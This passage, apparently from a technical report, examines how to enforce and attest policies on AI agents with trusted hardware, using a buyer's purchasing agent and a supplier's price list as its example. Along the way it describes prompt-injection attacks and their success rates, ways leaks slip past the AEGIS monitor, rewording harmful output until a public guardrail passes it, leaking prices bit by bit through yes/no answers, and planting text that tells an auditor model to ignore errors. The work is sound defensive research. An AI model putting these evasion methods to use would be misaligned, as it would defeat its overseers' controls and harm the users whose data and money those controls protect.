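The agent must have no way around the enforcement point. The surest method is to give the agent's process no network access of its own and no password for the ordering system. The enforcement point keeps the password and uses it only after approving an order. Very general tools make orders harder to check. If the agent orders through a web browser, the enforcement point may receive only the screen coordinates of a click, not the order amount.

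The agent must also be unable to alter the enforcement point. An agent that can write files or run commands might replace the policy, so the enforcement point should run in a separate process with its own memory. Any tool that executes code written by the model should also be isolated from the enforcement point in this way.

The evidence has to cover the policy and every value the policy reads. A monthly spending limit depends on the date. If the cloud provider sets the machine's clock forward to the first of next month, the harness starts a new total. A limit in euros also depends on an exchange rate if the agent may order in dollars. The builder can find a trustworthy source for each value or write a policy that doesn't need it. For example, the harness could refuse orders that aren't in euros and start a new total only when an authorized person signs a renewal.

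Finally, the enforcement point must keep any total or count across restarts and protect it against rollback as described in the previous section. If it cannot read its saved total, it must refuse orders instead of assuming zero.

### A spending cap that holds for every input

Let L be the limit, T the protected total and a the amount of a requested order, all in whole cents to avoid rounding. For each order, the enforcement point does the following:

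1. It refuses the order unless a > 0 and T + a ≤ L.
2. It sets T to T + a and saves the new total.
3. It sends the order, with a as the most that the supplier may charge.

T starts at zero, and step 1 never lets it rise above L. Since the enforcement point adds each order to T before sending it, the orders it has sent can never add up to more than T, and therefore never to more than L. The model plays no part in this argument, so the limit holds for any prompt, document or memory. With L at 10,000 euros, a month might look like this:

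| Requested order | Total before | Decision | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0 | Accept | 4,000 |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | Accept | 9,000 |
| 2,000 | 9,000 | Refuse, because the total would be 11,000 | 9,000 |
| −3,000 | 9,000 | Refuse, because the amount is negative | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | Accept | 10,000 |

Without the check for negative amounts, the fourth request would have lowered the total and made room for another 3,000 euros of orders. The enforcement point must also finish steps 1 and 2 for one order before it starts on the next. Otherwise it could check two orders for 1,500 euros each against the same total of 8,000, pass both, and bring real spending to 11,000.

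If the machine crashes between steps 2 and 3, the total includes an order that the supplier never received. The buyer loses some of its allowance, but the limit still holds. The harness should reduce the total after a cancellation only if the supplier has signed a confirmation.

The proof covers only amounts. A hijacked agent could still spend all 10,000 euros on connectors that nobody needs. The buyer's staff can also place orders by other means.

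### Why the price list is harder to protect

As the second section noted, code can check an amount but cannot reliably tell whether a message gives away a price. One possible defense is to label the price list and everything derived from it, and block labeled data from leaving. Haldar and colleagues suggested this kind of information-flow analysis as future work, to convince a server that a client is not leaking confidential data. An analyzer can follow a value from one variable to the next in ordinary code, but any word of a language model's output may depend on any word of its prompt. So once the price list is in the prompt, the label has to cover everything the model writes.

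Searching outgoing messages for the listed prices would catch only careless leaks. The agent could write "nine forty" or "six percent below your last offer". It could also reveal a price without writing any number. Suppose a competitor knows the supplier's price is between 0.00 and 10.23 euros, which leaves 1,024 possible values in cents. The competitor asks the buyer's agent whether an offer of 5.11 would be lower than the supplier's price, and a truthful yes or no halves the range. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ten answers reveal the price to the cent, although each one is an ordinary reply in a negotiation.

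An exact policy therefore has to control channels instead of wording. Once the harness has given the list to the model, the enforcement point can block messages to everyone except the supplier. It also has to block writing to notes or logs that others can read, as well as web searches and page requests, because their text goes to outside servers. The model must run on attested hardware, not behind an outside API. The block must stay in place, and the agent cannot negotiate with anyone else, until the harness has deleted every copy of the list and restarted the agent from its measured state.

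Dividing the work between two agents would reduce this drawback. One agent negotiates with outside parties without seeing the list. The the second agent reads the list and has no outside channel; it can answer the first agent's questions only with "order" or "decline". It may also return nothing, so each use has three possible outcomes and reveals at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. The harness should release the answer at a fixed time so that the delay reveals nothing more. It also has to limit the number of questions and keep the count of questions already asked through restarts, because ten questions would again be enough to find a price.

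### Omega: checking each action before it happens

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, built a system in which software outside the agent checks its actions. Their system, Omega, runs many agents in one AMD confidential virtual machine and divides the machine into hardware privilege levels:

| Level | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 (highest) | A small monitor with a virtual TPM, which the hardware measures at launch |
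| 1 | The platform, and an orchestrator that contains the policy engine |
| 2 | The agents and models, each in its own sandbox |

An agent has no direct access to the network or disk and must request access from the levels above it. The model runs on an Nvidia H100 GPU in confidential mode, so prompts do not go to an outside provider.

Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, so repeating all of this for every request would be slow. Omega therefore stores these measurements. For each request, it adds only measurements of the input, the user's policy and the result, which takes about 0.2 seconds. Using an automated prover, Bodea and colleagues showed that if a user accepts the report, the result came from a genuine Omega instance with the required configuration. The proof covers the attestation protocol but does not show that any particular policy is adequate.

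A policy can refer to the recipient of a call, the function, the values of its arguments and the number of calls so far. The published list of conditions has no running total of amounts, but a builder could approximate the supplier's cap with a rule like this one, in simplified form:

functionIs("order") ∧ le(argVal("total"), 2500) ∧ le(numCalls("order"), 4)

Here ∧ means "and", and le means "less than or equal to". Four orders of at most 2,500 euros each cannot exceed 10,000 euros in total, but this rule would also refuse a single order for 3,000 euros. The same language could restrict the agent that holds the price list to one call with the argument "order" or "decline".

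Bodea and colleagues tested the engine with simulated tools and the model GPT-OSS-120B. In each of five scenarios, they added a malicious instruction to the model's context and ran each of 20 user prompts ten times.

| Attack | Success without a policy | Rule that blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Send private data to an attacker | 99.5% | Approved servers and email addresses only |
| Repeat a purchase | 90% | Maximum number of calls |
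| Read forbidden files | 100% | Approved files only |
| Use privileged tools | 99.5% | No tool without explicit permission |
| Increase a money transfer | 100% | The user must confirm |

With the rules in place, no attack succeeded, although in the last case this depends on the user noticing the wrong amount. The researchers wrote a rule for each attack they had designed, so the result shows that the engine enforces the rules it has, but not that a builder will think of all the rules an agent needs. The rule against sending out private data restricts only who can receive it, so it would not stop the buyer's agent from giving the supplier's prices to a competitor it is allowed to negotiate with.

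After the policy engine blocked a harmful action, the agent often still failed to do the user's task. Without an attack, GPT-OSS-120B made the correct tool call for 99 percent of prompts. The malicious instruction reduced this to 71.2 percent. The policy engine's refusals prompted the model to try again, which raised the rate only to 81 percent. For an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding rates were 76, 18.3 and 27.3 percent.

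Each policy check took 39.8 milliseconds, less than 2.5 percent of the roughly 1.67 seconds a model call took. In a separate test with agents working on websites, each step took on average 36 percent longer in Omega than in ordinary containers and 7 percent longer than in ordinary virtual machines. Omega was 5 to 20 percent faster than a setup that gave each agent its own confidential virtual machine.

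However, the prototype in these tests did not yet use the hardware privilege levels or the measured startup, so the tests provide no evidence that the hardware barrier would keep a hostile agent away from the policy engine. Bodea and colleagues estimated that the privilege levels would add at most 0.03 percent to the running time, which seems minor.

### AEGIS: detecting a violation afterward

*Attestation is All You Need* presents AEGIS, a system that checks agents' actions on shared supercomputers after they happen. It is unrelated to the router system of the same name in an earlier section. Each agent gets a signed profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use, how much data it may send, and whether it may exchange data with other agents. A monitor in the Linux kernel records when the agent opens a file, makes a connection, sends data or starts a program. Once a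 second, a collector signs these records and sends them to a central verifier. If the verifier finds a violation of the profile, it can have the computing center slow the agent's job, cut it off from shared storage, suspend it or end it.

The researchers tested four attacks. Three used malicious instructions hidden in shared project files, in a temporary folder shared with another user's job, or in the output of a compromised tool. In the fourth, one hijacked agent left data in a shared folder and another sent it out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, typically after half a second. The verifier used about 0.04 percent of the processor's time. In simulated comparisons, a conventional leak detector, a file-access audit and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four attacks. AEGIS can also search for known injection phrases, but this search is off by default. In a simulated run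 without it, AEGIS missed the attack through the compromised tool.

A half-second delay is short enough to stop an agent from copying a large scientific dataset, but too long to protect a price list. The agents had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected the transfer. If a part number and price take 15 bytes, 519 bytes is enough for more than 30 of the supplier's prices. Checking every 100 milliseconds cut the delay to about 50 milliseconds, but an agent can still send a single message in that time.

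A leak through the model's own API is harder to detect because the connection is encrypted, the profile has to allow it, and large prompts are normal. AEGIS can monitor the destination and volume of the traffic, but if the agent adds a few hundred bytes of secrets to a prompt and stays within its data allowance, the kernel's records look the same as they would for legitimate work.

There were no false alarms in six harmless workflows with 42 actions, but this is a small sample. If the actions were independent samples of normal work, the formula from the section on replay would give an upper limit of about 7 percent for the false alarm rate per action, with 95 percent confidence.

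AEGIS also assumes that the kernel, the collector and the scheduler are trustworthy. That is reasonable for a computing center that supervises its users' agents, but not for the supplier, who has reason to doubt the buyer, because the buyer would control all three. The monitor's reports could serve as evidence only if the buyer ran the monitor inside a TEE and included it in the measurements.

### Proof-of-Guardrail: attesting a safety filter

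Proof-of-Guardrail, the system by Jin and colleagues described in the first section, measures a public safety filter, or guardrail, and leaves the developer's agent private. It is meant for agents spread over different platforms, which have no auditor whom everyone trusts. The enforcement works as follows:

1. The developer builds an enclave image that contains the guardrail, a small Linux system and a local proxy for model calls. Amazon's hardware measures the image when the enclave starts.
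2. A startup script isolates the enclave from the network, apart from approved proxies, and activates the guardrail.
3. The developer's private agent loads.
4. The agent can reach a model only through the local proxy. The proxy applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs, and forwards the calls to GPT-5.1 at an outside API.
5. When someone requests proof, a program in the enclave obtains the signed document, which the user checks against the public source code.

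The proxy enforces the policy. It can check tool calls because the model has to write them before the agent can carry them out. If the private agent contained its own code, that code might act without calling the model, and the proxy would have nothing to check. This is a good reason to follow the paper's advice to allow only prompts in step 3.

In the tampering tests described earlier, each kind of change failed a different check: an altered guardrail gave the wrong measurement, an altered document had an invalid signature, and an altered response did not match the hash.

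Jin and colleagues measured the delay with two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and Loki, a program that searches the web to check facts.

| Step | In the enclave | Without a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Agent's response in that test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Agent's response in that test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |

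The signed document adds about 98 milliseconds. Times varied widely between requests, so the percentages are rough. The delay is probably acceptable for a chat bot, but if an agent places orders, a price could easily change during a 20-second fact check.

The enclave ran on a machine that costs $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month. An ordinary machine that can run the same agent costs $0.0104 an hour, or about $8 a month. The enclave needs a larger machine because it has to hold the whole guardrail system in memory. The difference hardly matters to a manufacturer, but it could deter someone who runs a free bot.

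The accuracy of the guardrails is a bigger problem. Llama Guard 3 caught only the 54 percent of unsafe content mentioned in the first section, a recall of 0.54. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.59. The usual combined score is

F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

where 1 would be perfect. Loki scored 0.76 at identifying false statements and 0.67 at identifying true ones.

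Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting a proof of guardrail execution as a proof of safety, because guardrails make mistakes and can be deliberately evaded. Since the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can run a private copy and reword a harmful message until it passes. If each version had an independent 46 percent chance of passing, at least one of five would pass with probability 1 − 0.54⁵, or about 95 percent. Versions of the same message are not independent, but the developer can also learn from each failure. The paper's example is a financial news agent that defeats its guardrail and presents valid proofs alongside misleading advice.

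The Telegram version proves less because the agent can decide when to offer a proof, and the signed hash covers the response but not the user's question. A dishonest developer could present a genuine response, such as "Yes, that is safe", as the answer to a different question.

Jin and colleagues recommend that users insist on proofs for guardrails that researchers and testers consider best practice, because most users cannot judge a guardrail from its code. This would rule out obviously weak filters, but a determined developer could still test messages against the best public guardrail.

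### Exact rules and learned classifiers

Attestation can show equally well that the spending cap ran and that Llama Guard ran, but the supplier can conclude more from the cap. The supplier can prove from the cap's code that no order will take the total above the limit. For a classifier like Llama Guard, the supplier has only an error rate on a set of test messages. That rate may not apply to other kinds of messages, and is least likely to apply to messages written to defeat the classifier.

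Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, make a similar distinction. They argue that training a model against a learned measure of human preferences produces silent errors that accumulate, whereas a formal rule, such as required approval for shell commands, has visible failures that people can fix within hours. They conclude that the harness should enforce safety. However, the runtime mechanisms they consider suitable include Llama Guard, which is itself a learned model, so a check is not exact just because it runs in the harness.

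Exact rules can also fail silently. *Attestation is All You Need* acknowledges that actions a profile doesn't cover do not count as violations. Similarly, if a policy misspells the name of a tool whose calls it is supposed to count, the count stays at zero and the limit never takes effect. But a reviewer can find such a mistake by reading the rule or by trying to place one more order than the limit allows, whereas nobody can find all the cases a classifier misses by reading its weights.

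A rule is also only as exact as the values it uses. If a language model decides which products are restricted, the rule "never order restricted chemicals" will be misapplied whenever the model misclassifies a product. A fixed list of approved product numbers avoids this. A rule that requires human approval has a similar weakness, because it guarantees that someone approved the order but not that they read it.

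Ng and colleagues also propose using exact rules to refuse an agent's claim that it has finished a task until the harness has specific evidence. They examined the public documentation of 12 agent systems and found such a requirement described in only two. The buyer's harness could, for instance, mark an order as placed only after receiving the supplier's signed confirmation, regardless of the model's output.

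The buyer can use both kinds of check for different purposes. The exact rules should cover whatever the supplier must be able to rely on, such as the spending limit and the blocked channels. Within those rules, a classifier can screen the agent's messages for insults, false promises or signs of a hijacked conversation. It will miss some of them, but its errors cannot raise the spending limit or reopen a blocked channel.

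## Deciding what to accept from a counterpart agent

The supplier now has to decide whether to send the price list, and whether to rely on the agent's monthly spending cap and deliver on credit. Each decision needs its own assessment of the agent, because the same quote can settle the question about the cap but have little bearing on the one about the list.

### From a claim to a verdict

The supplier can appraise each claim in four steps:

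1. It states the claim it needs, including the action, the amount or data, and the period. "The buyer's agent is trustworthy" is too vague to check.
2. It lists everything that could make the claim false. The inventory in the second section is a good starting point.
3. It gives each item on the list one of the labels below.
4. It accepts, asks for more evidence, lowers the stakes or refuses.

| Label | Meaning | What the supplier can conclude |
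|---|---|---|
| Measured | The quote covers the item's hash, and the supplier knows what the hash stands for | The machine loaded the approved version |
| Constrained by policy | The item can be anything, but measured code blocks the harmful result | The harm cannot come from this item |
| Recorded | A log covered by the quote contains the item | Someone can establish afterward what happened |
| Unverified | There is no evidence | Nothing |

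The supplier can accept a claim if every item is measured or constrained, or is something it knowingly trusts, such as Intel's signing keys. If the buyer could produce the missing evidence, the supplier asks for it. Otherwise it reduces what it puts at risk to an amount it could bear to lose, and refuses if it can't.

A log is more useful for recovering money than for protecting secrets. If an order breaks the rules, the log may help the supplier get the money back, but it can't undo the disclosure of a price to a competitor.

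### The spending cap and the price list

Suppose the buyer has adopted the main measures from earlier sections. Its quote covers the harness, prompt, settings and tool definitions, an enforcement point applies the cap, and a counter protects the total. The model runs behind an outside API, and the agent also negotiates with the supplier's competitors. The supplier needs two claims to be true:

- *Spending cap.* The agent will not place orders worth more than 10,000 euros in total this month.
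- *Price list.* No competitor or other customer will learn the supplier's prices through the agent while the list is valid.

| Dependency | For the spending cap | For the price list |
|---|---|---|
| Harness and enforcement point | Measured | Measured |
| System prompt | Constrained by policy | Measured, but the model may disobey it |
| Model and its provider | Constrained by policy | Unverified |
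| Documents, messages and tool results | Constrained by policy | Recorded |
| Saved notes | Constrained by policy | Recorded |
| Running total | Constrained by policy, with a counter | Irrelevant |
| Wording of outgoing messages | Irrelevant | Unverified |
| Hardware keys and physical access | Trusted | Trusted |

The supplier can accept the claim about the cap. It should request a new quote before each large order, and remember that the buyer's staff can still order by telephone. It can also limit its loss by refusing to let unpaid deliveries exceed 10,000 euros.

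The last row needs some thought. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) cites an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers extracted signing keys from current TEE platforms by tapping the memory connection with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key can forge quotes, so the supplier has more reason to trust a machine in a cloud provider's guarded data center than one in the buyer's own office. A quote does not normally show where the machine is, so the supplier should ask the cloud provider to confirm the location.

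The evidence in four rows is too weak for the price list. The model's provider sees the prices, and no rule can recognize every message that reveals one. The incoming texts and the saved notes are only recorded, and either might contain an injected instruction.

A rough calculation helps to choose among the remaining verdicts. Let G be the supplier's gain from sending the data, L its loss if the data leaks, and p the probability of a leak. Sending the data pays only if

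p < G / L

If the deal would earn the supplier 1,000 euros and a leak of the full list would cost 50,000, sending the list is worthwhile only if the probability of a leak is below 2 percent. None of the evidence supports a figure that low. But if the buyer needs only ten parts, and a leak of those ten prices would cost 2,000 euros, the deal is worthwhile at any probability below 50 percent. The supplier should therefore refuse to send the full list and offer the ten prices instead.

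It could also tell the buyer what would change the verdict. If the buyer ran the model on attested hardware and gave the list only to an agent without outside channels, as described in the previous section, the supplier could mark the model and its messages as constrained. A smaller improvement, such as identifying the hosted model, would not be enough. *AI Identity* describes SVIP, a protocol that uses a model's internal states to show which model produced an answer, but the model's provider could still read the prices.

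### Why the buyer may not show everything

Five principles of remote attestation from 2011 are useful for judging such requests. Evidence should be fresh. Comprehensive information about the machine should be accessible. The machine's owner should be able to limit what others learn. Each claim should have an explicit meaning, so that a verifier can combine several claims into a decision. The mechanism that produces the evidence should be trustworthy.

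Comprehensive evidence and limited disclosure often conflict. The supplier would like to read the buyer's prompt, but the prompt may state the highest price the buyer will pay. The buyer would prefer to reveal only that its machine passed, but then the supplier could not check what the machine passed.

The order in which the machine collects evidence also affects what that evidence shows. If a monitor reports on the harness before anyone has checked the monitor, an intruder could make the monitor give a false report and then restore it before it is checked. The supplier should require the machine to collect evidence about the monitor first.

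Even a buyer with no secrets has reasons not to measure everything.

Every new version needs a new reference value. If the buyer changes its prompt weekly and its harness and operating system monthly, it produces 52 + 12 + 12 = 76 new values a year. If 40 suppliers must each approve every value, they make 3,040 approvals a year. Suppliers could reduce this number by approving ranges of versions, as Zhou suggests for tools, and could still exclude versions with known flaws.

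Each added measurement increases the amount of code that must be trusted. It needs a program to make it and often another to interpret it, and a bug in either can produce false evidence. For their short router program, Xie and colleagues expect each client, or its coding agent, to review the source. The client then rebuilds the program and accepts its hash only if the result matches the operator's published manifest and the manifest appears in a public log. They acknowledge that this relies on review rather than proof, so a malicious author could still hide something in the source.

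If the buyer's harness is proprietary, the supplier can't calculate the expected hash and has to accept the value the buyer supplies. A match then shows only that the machine is running whatever program has that hash. Under the procedure above, the harness is therefore unverified, even though its hash is in the quote.

### Tying an audit of private code to its hash

An auditor can report on the code behind such a hash without publishing the code. In one method that Allen and colleagues describe in their survey, a language model inside a TEE checks the agent's private code for known vulnerabilities, unsafe dependencies and backdoors. The TEE then signs the result together with the code's hash. When the supplier later receives a quote with the same hash, it knows that the audit covered the program it is dealing with.

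They prefer this to a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. Such a proof is about a fixed piece of code and does not show that the machine at the other end of the connection is running that code. A property such as "contains no backdoor" is also hard to express in the mathematical form the proof requires.

Imamura sets out the links between source code and running program in more detail, using two programs that anyone can inspect, a builder and an auditor. Each runs in a TEE and produces a signed certificate:

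- The builder's certificate contains the hash of the source code, h_S, the hash of the build settings, h_C, and the measurement m_B of the finished program.
- The auditor's certificate contains the same h_S and h_C, the audit's public settings and the verdict.

The supplier checks that both certificates come from the expected programs and agree on h_S and h_C. It then compares m_B with the measurement m in the buyer's live quote. If m = m_B, the running program came from the audited source. These checks provide stronger evidence than the third-party certificates of Sadeghi and Stüble, which prove that someone signed a statement but not that anyone inspected the code.

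The method also works for a prompt or a file of model weights, neither of which needs a builder. For the buyer's prompt, the hash in the audit certificate must match the prompt's entry in the register log, so both programs must use the same canonical form, including any random value the buyer added to prevent guessing. Allen and colleagues state that the hash reveals nothing about private code, but Imamura notes that this holds only if the contents are too unpredictable to guess.

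For a model, the verdict could be a test score. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes binding benchmark results to hashes of the weights, code and audit version. It keeps the test data secret so developers cannot prepare the model for the questions.

Imamura's prototype runs Bandit, a program that searches Python code for security problems, inside an Intel SGX enclave and signs the result together with the script's hash, but it does not include the builder. The certificates don't cover libraries that the program loads from its environment at runtime, so the buyer has to measure those separately. If the hardware maker revokes the platform version on which a certificate was issued, the developer must repeat the build and the audit on a repaired machine. If the rebuilt program has a different hash, the buyer must also install it.

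### What the auditor's errors do to the claim

A valid certificate can still contain a wrong verdict. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes a similar use of a model to check private code and calls the result a "soft guarantee".

Suppose that 10 percent of the agents the supplier meets contain a harmful flaw, that the auditor passes 20 percent of the flawed ones, and that it wrongly rejects 10 percent of the sound ones. The probability that an agent with a passing certificate is flawed is then

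(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 2.4%

The audit has reduced the risk from 10 percent to 2.4 percent. But Imamura points out that a developer can run many audits and show only the favorable ones. If a developer can try ten times and the auditor's errors are independent, a flawed agent has an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of passing at least once, and a sound agent almost always will. The risk after a pass rises to about 9 percent, so the certificate provides almost no evidence that the agent is sound. Imamura recommends that the relying party specify the audit settings it requires. A public log of every attempt would also help, if the audit program cannot run without making an entry.

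*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) provides some evidence of how reliable a model is as an auditor. In the paper's system, one agent breaks a question about private code into smaller ones, and an auditor built on Gemini 3 Pro Preview answers each with true, false, unsure or error. Rowstron tested it on the code of 21 published computer science papers, with five questions for each. An audit took about 20 to 85 minutes.

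Two of the questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. With the right paper, 37 of the 42 answers were "yes", and Rowstron judged the other five to be correct observations about the code. When the system received a randomly chosen wrong paper, all 42 answers were "no".

The other three questions concerned completeness, quality and cryptography, so their answers should not have depended on the paper. By Rowstron's count, 18 of these 63 answers changed. The question closest to the supplier's concerns was whether the cryptography was correct, and its answer changed between runs for eight of the 21 projects. Rowstron also compared the first run with Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the code, and found that 11 answers differed. In one case the auditor reported insecure home-made cryptography where the coding tool found a standard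 library, and in another it called a project complete where the coding tool found only empty source files. Both systems used Gemini models, so they may share errors that this comparison cannot reveal.

The auditor appears to be good at recognizing a completely wrong program but much less dependable on matters of judgment. The test included no code written to deceive it, and Allen and colleagues list deceptive code as an open research question. For example, the buyer could hide a sentence in the code telling the auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron accepts that the auditor has to read such text and relies on a signed record of every file it reads, which would expose the trick later. That might deter a buyer with a reputation to lose, but it would not make the supplier's leaked prices secret again.

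The audit can also leak information from the buyer to the supplier. With four possible answers, each question reveals at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits. That is too few to reconstruct a program or a 256-bit key. But as in the previous section's example, a price may take only 10 bits, so a supplier could use one session to learn eight of the buyer's maximum prices. Rowstron suggests letting the audited party approve the questions first, which would suit the buyer here. The experiment only emulated the TEE and sent the code to an outside model, so a real deployment would also need an attested model to keep the code private.

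### Testing what measurement cannot settle

Agents commonly advertise their abilities in an agent card, a structured description that other agents use to decide whom to give work to. Allen and colleagues note that these cards are an agent's own claims about itself. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, an open-source tool that tests whether an agent keeps to its card. For an agent that reports current weather, it generates three kinds of request:

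| Request | Example | Expected behavior |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | The weather in Paris | Look it up |
| Out of scope | Schedule a meeting | Refuse |
| Near miss | Last winter's snowfall in Boston | Refuse, because the card covers only current weather |

A language model scores each answer from 0 to 1. If AgentTrust also has access to the agent's tool calls, it identifies which tools the agent normally uses for in-scope requests and compares the other calls with these. Using a declared tool for an out-of-scope request halves the score for that answer. One call to an undeclared tool sets the agent's entire score to zero.

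An agent's tool calls can contradict its text. It may refuse a request after calling a tool that its card does not mention, or answer a question about today's weather without looking it up. Red Hat reports that violations cluster around near misses, but gives no overall figures. The testing tool covers only single exchanges, its judge may share weaknesses with the agent, and it may flag the use of a legitimate but rarely used tool as a violation.

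A useful near-miss question for testing the buyer's agent would be "What discount does your current supplier give you?" The supplier normally sees only the reply, but it could also check the agent's tool calls if the measured harness signed its log of them. The test results remain relevant until a hash changes or the API provider changes the model.

Tests could supply the missing estimate of p for the price list, but they would require thousands of conversations. Suppose the agent will have 50 conversations with outsiders while the list is valid. To keep the total probability of a leak below 2 percent, the probability per conversation must stay below about 0.04 percent. The supplier would need about 7,400 independent test conversations without a leak to be 95 percent confident of this, by the formula from the section on replay. Even then, the result would hold only for conversations like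 those in the test, and a competitor trying to extract prices would choose different ones.

### Whether the model or ordinary code should decide

The supplier's agent could show the buyer's attestation result to its own language model and let the model decide how much to disclose. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how models respond to such evidence.

The researchers used an NDAI zone, in which an inventor's agent and an investor's agent negotiate inside a TEE. The program releases the agreement if they reach one and deletes everything if they don't, so the inventor's agent can safely describe the invention in full. Each of ten models played the inventor's agent and replied to one request for technical details under four conditions. In the first two, the researchers told the model either that it was outside a TEE or that it was inside one. In the other two,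 they told it that it was inside a TEE and required it to call a verification tool, which reported success in one condition and failure in the other. With ten inventions and five repetitions, this gave 2,000 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored how much each reply disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

| Model | Told it is outside a TEE | Told it is inside | Inside, check passes | Inside, check fails |
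|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
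| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 |
| Average | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

An unsupported statement that the agent was in a TEE raised average disclosure by 0.142, and a successful check raised it by only another 0.023. That small average combines large changes in both directions. Seven models disclosed more after a successful check and three disclosed less, including GPT-4o, whose disclosure fell from 0.750 to 0.219. A failed check reduced disclosure in every model.

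Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can reliably detect danger but can't reliably verify safety. The claim about detecting danger seems too generous. GPT-5.2's disclosure after a failed check was still 0.437, higher than that of five of the other models after a successful check. A supplier that relied on such a model would disclose much of its price list to a machine that had just failed attestation.

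They also calculate an index that compares the effect of the attestation result with the effect of the statement alone. With CE for the change caused by the statement and AE for the further change after a successful check, it is

ARI = AE / (|CE| + |AE|)

Grok 3's index of 0.97 overstates how much attestation guides the model. The check raised its disclosure by only 0.105, and the index is high because the statement alone had almost no effect. The disclosure scores are more useful to a supplier than the index.

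The experiment has several weaknesses. The agents did not run in a TEE, and the tool returned a prepared answer, so no model examined a real quote. The versions with a tool also added an instruction to use it, which may have made some models more cautious even when the check passed. A low score may reflect good bargaining instead of distrust. The judge was also one of the ten models tested, and newer models may respond differently. Even so, average scores ranged from 0.163 to 0.926 for the same successful result, which is too wide for a decision that should depend on the evidence.

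Ordinary code should therefore make the acceptance decision. A program can verify the signatures, compare the hashes and look up the verdict for each type of data, and it gives the same answer every time. It also ignores a message in which the buyer's agent merely claims to have passed. Text of that kind influenced the models in the experiment. If the program can't complete a check, it should treat the check as failed.

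The code must also control access to the data. If the supplier's harness puts the full price list in the prompt and tells the model to wait for a successful check, the model can still reveal the list too early. The harness should store the list separately and add prices to the prompt only after the program has approved their release to this buyer. People at the supplier still have to write the policy, though a model can help, for example by flagging what changed in a new version of the buyer's prompt. During the negotiation, the supplier's model can offer discounts and answer questions freely, but it can reveal only the ten approved prices because no others are in its prompt.
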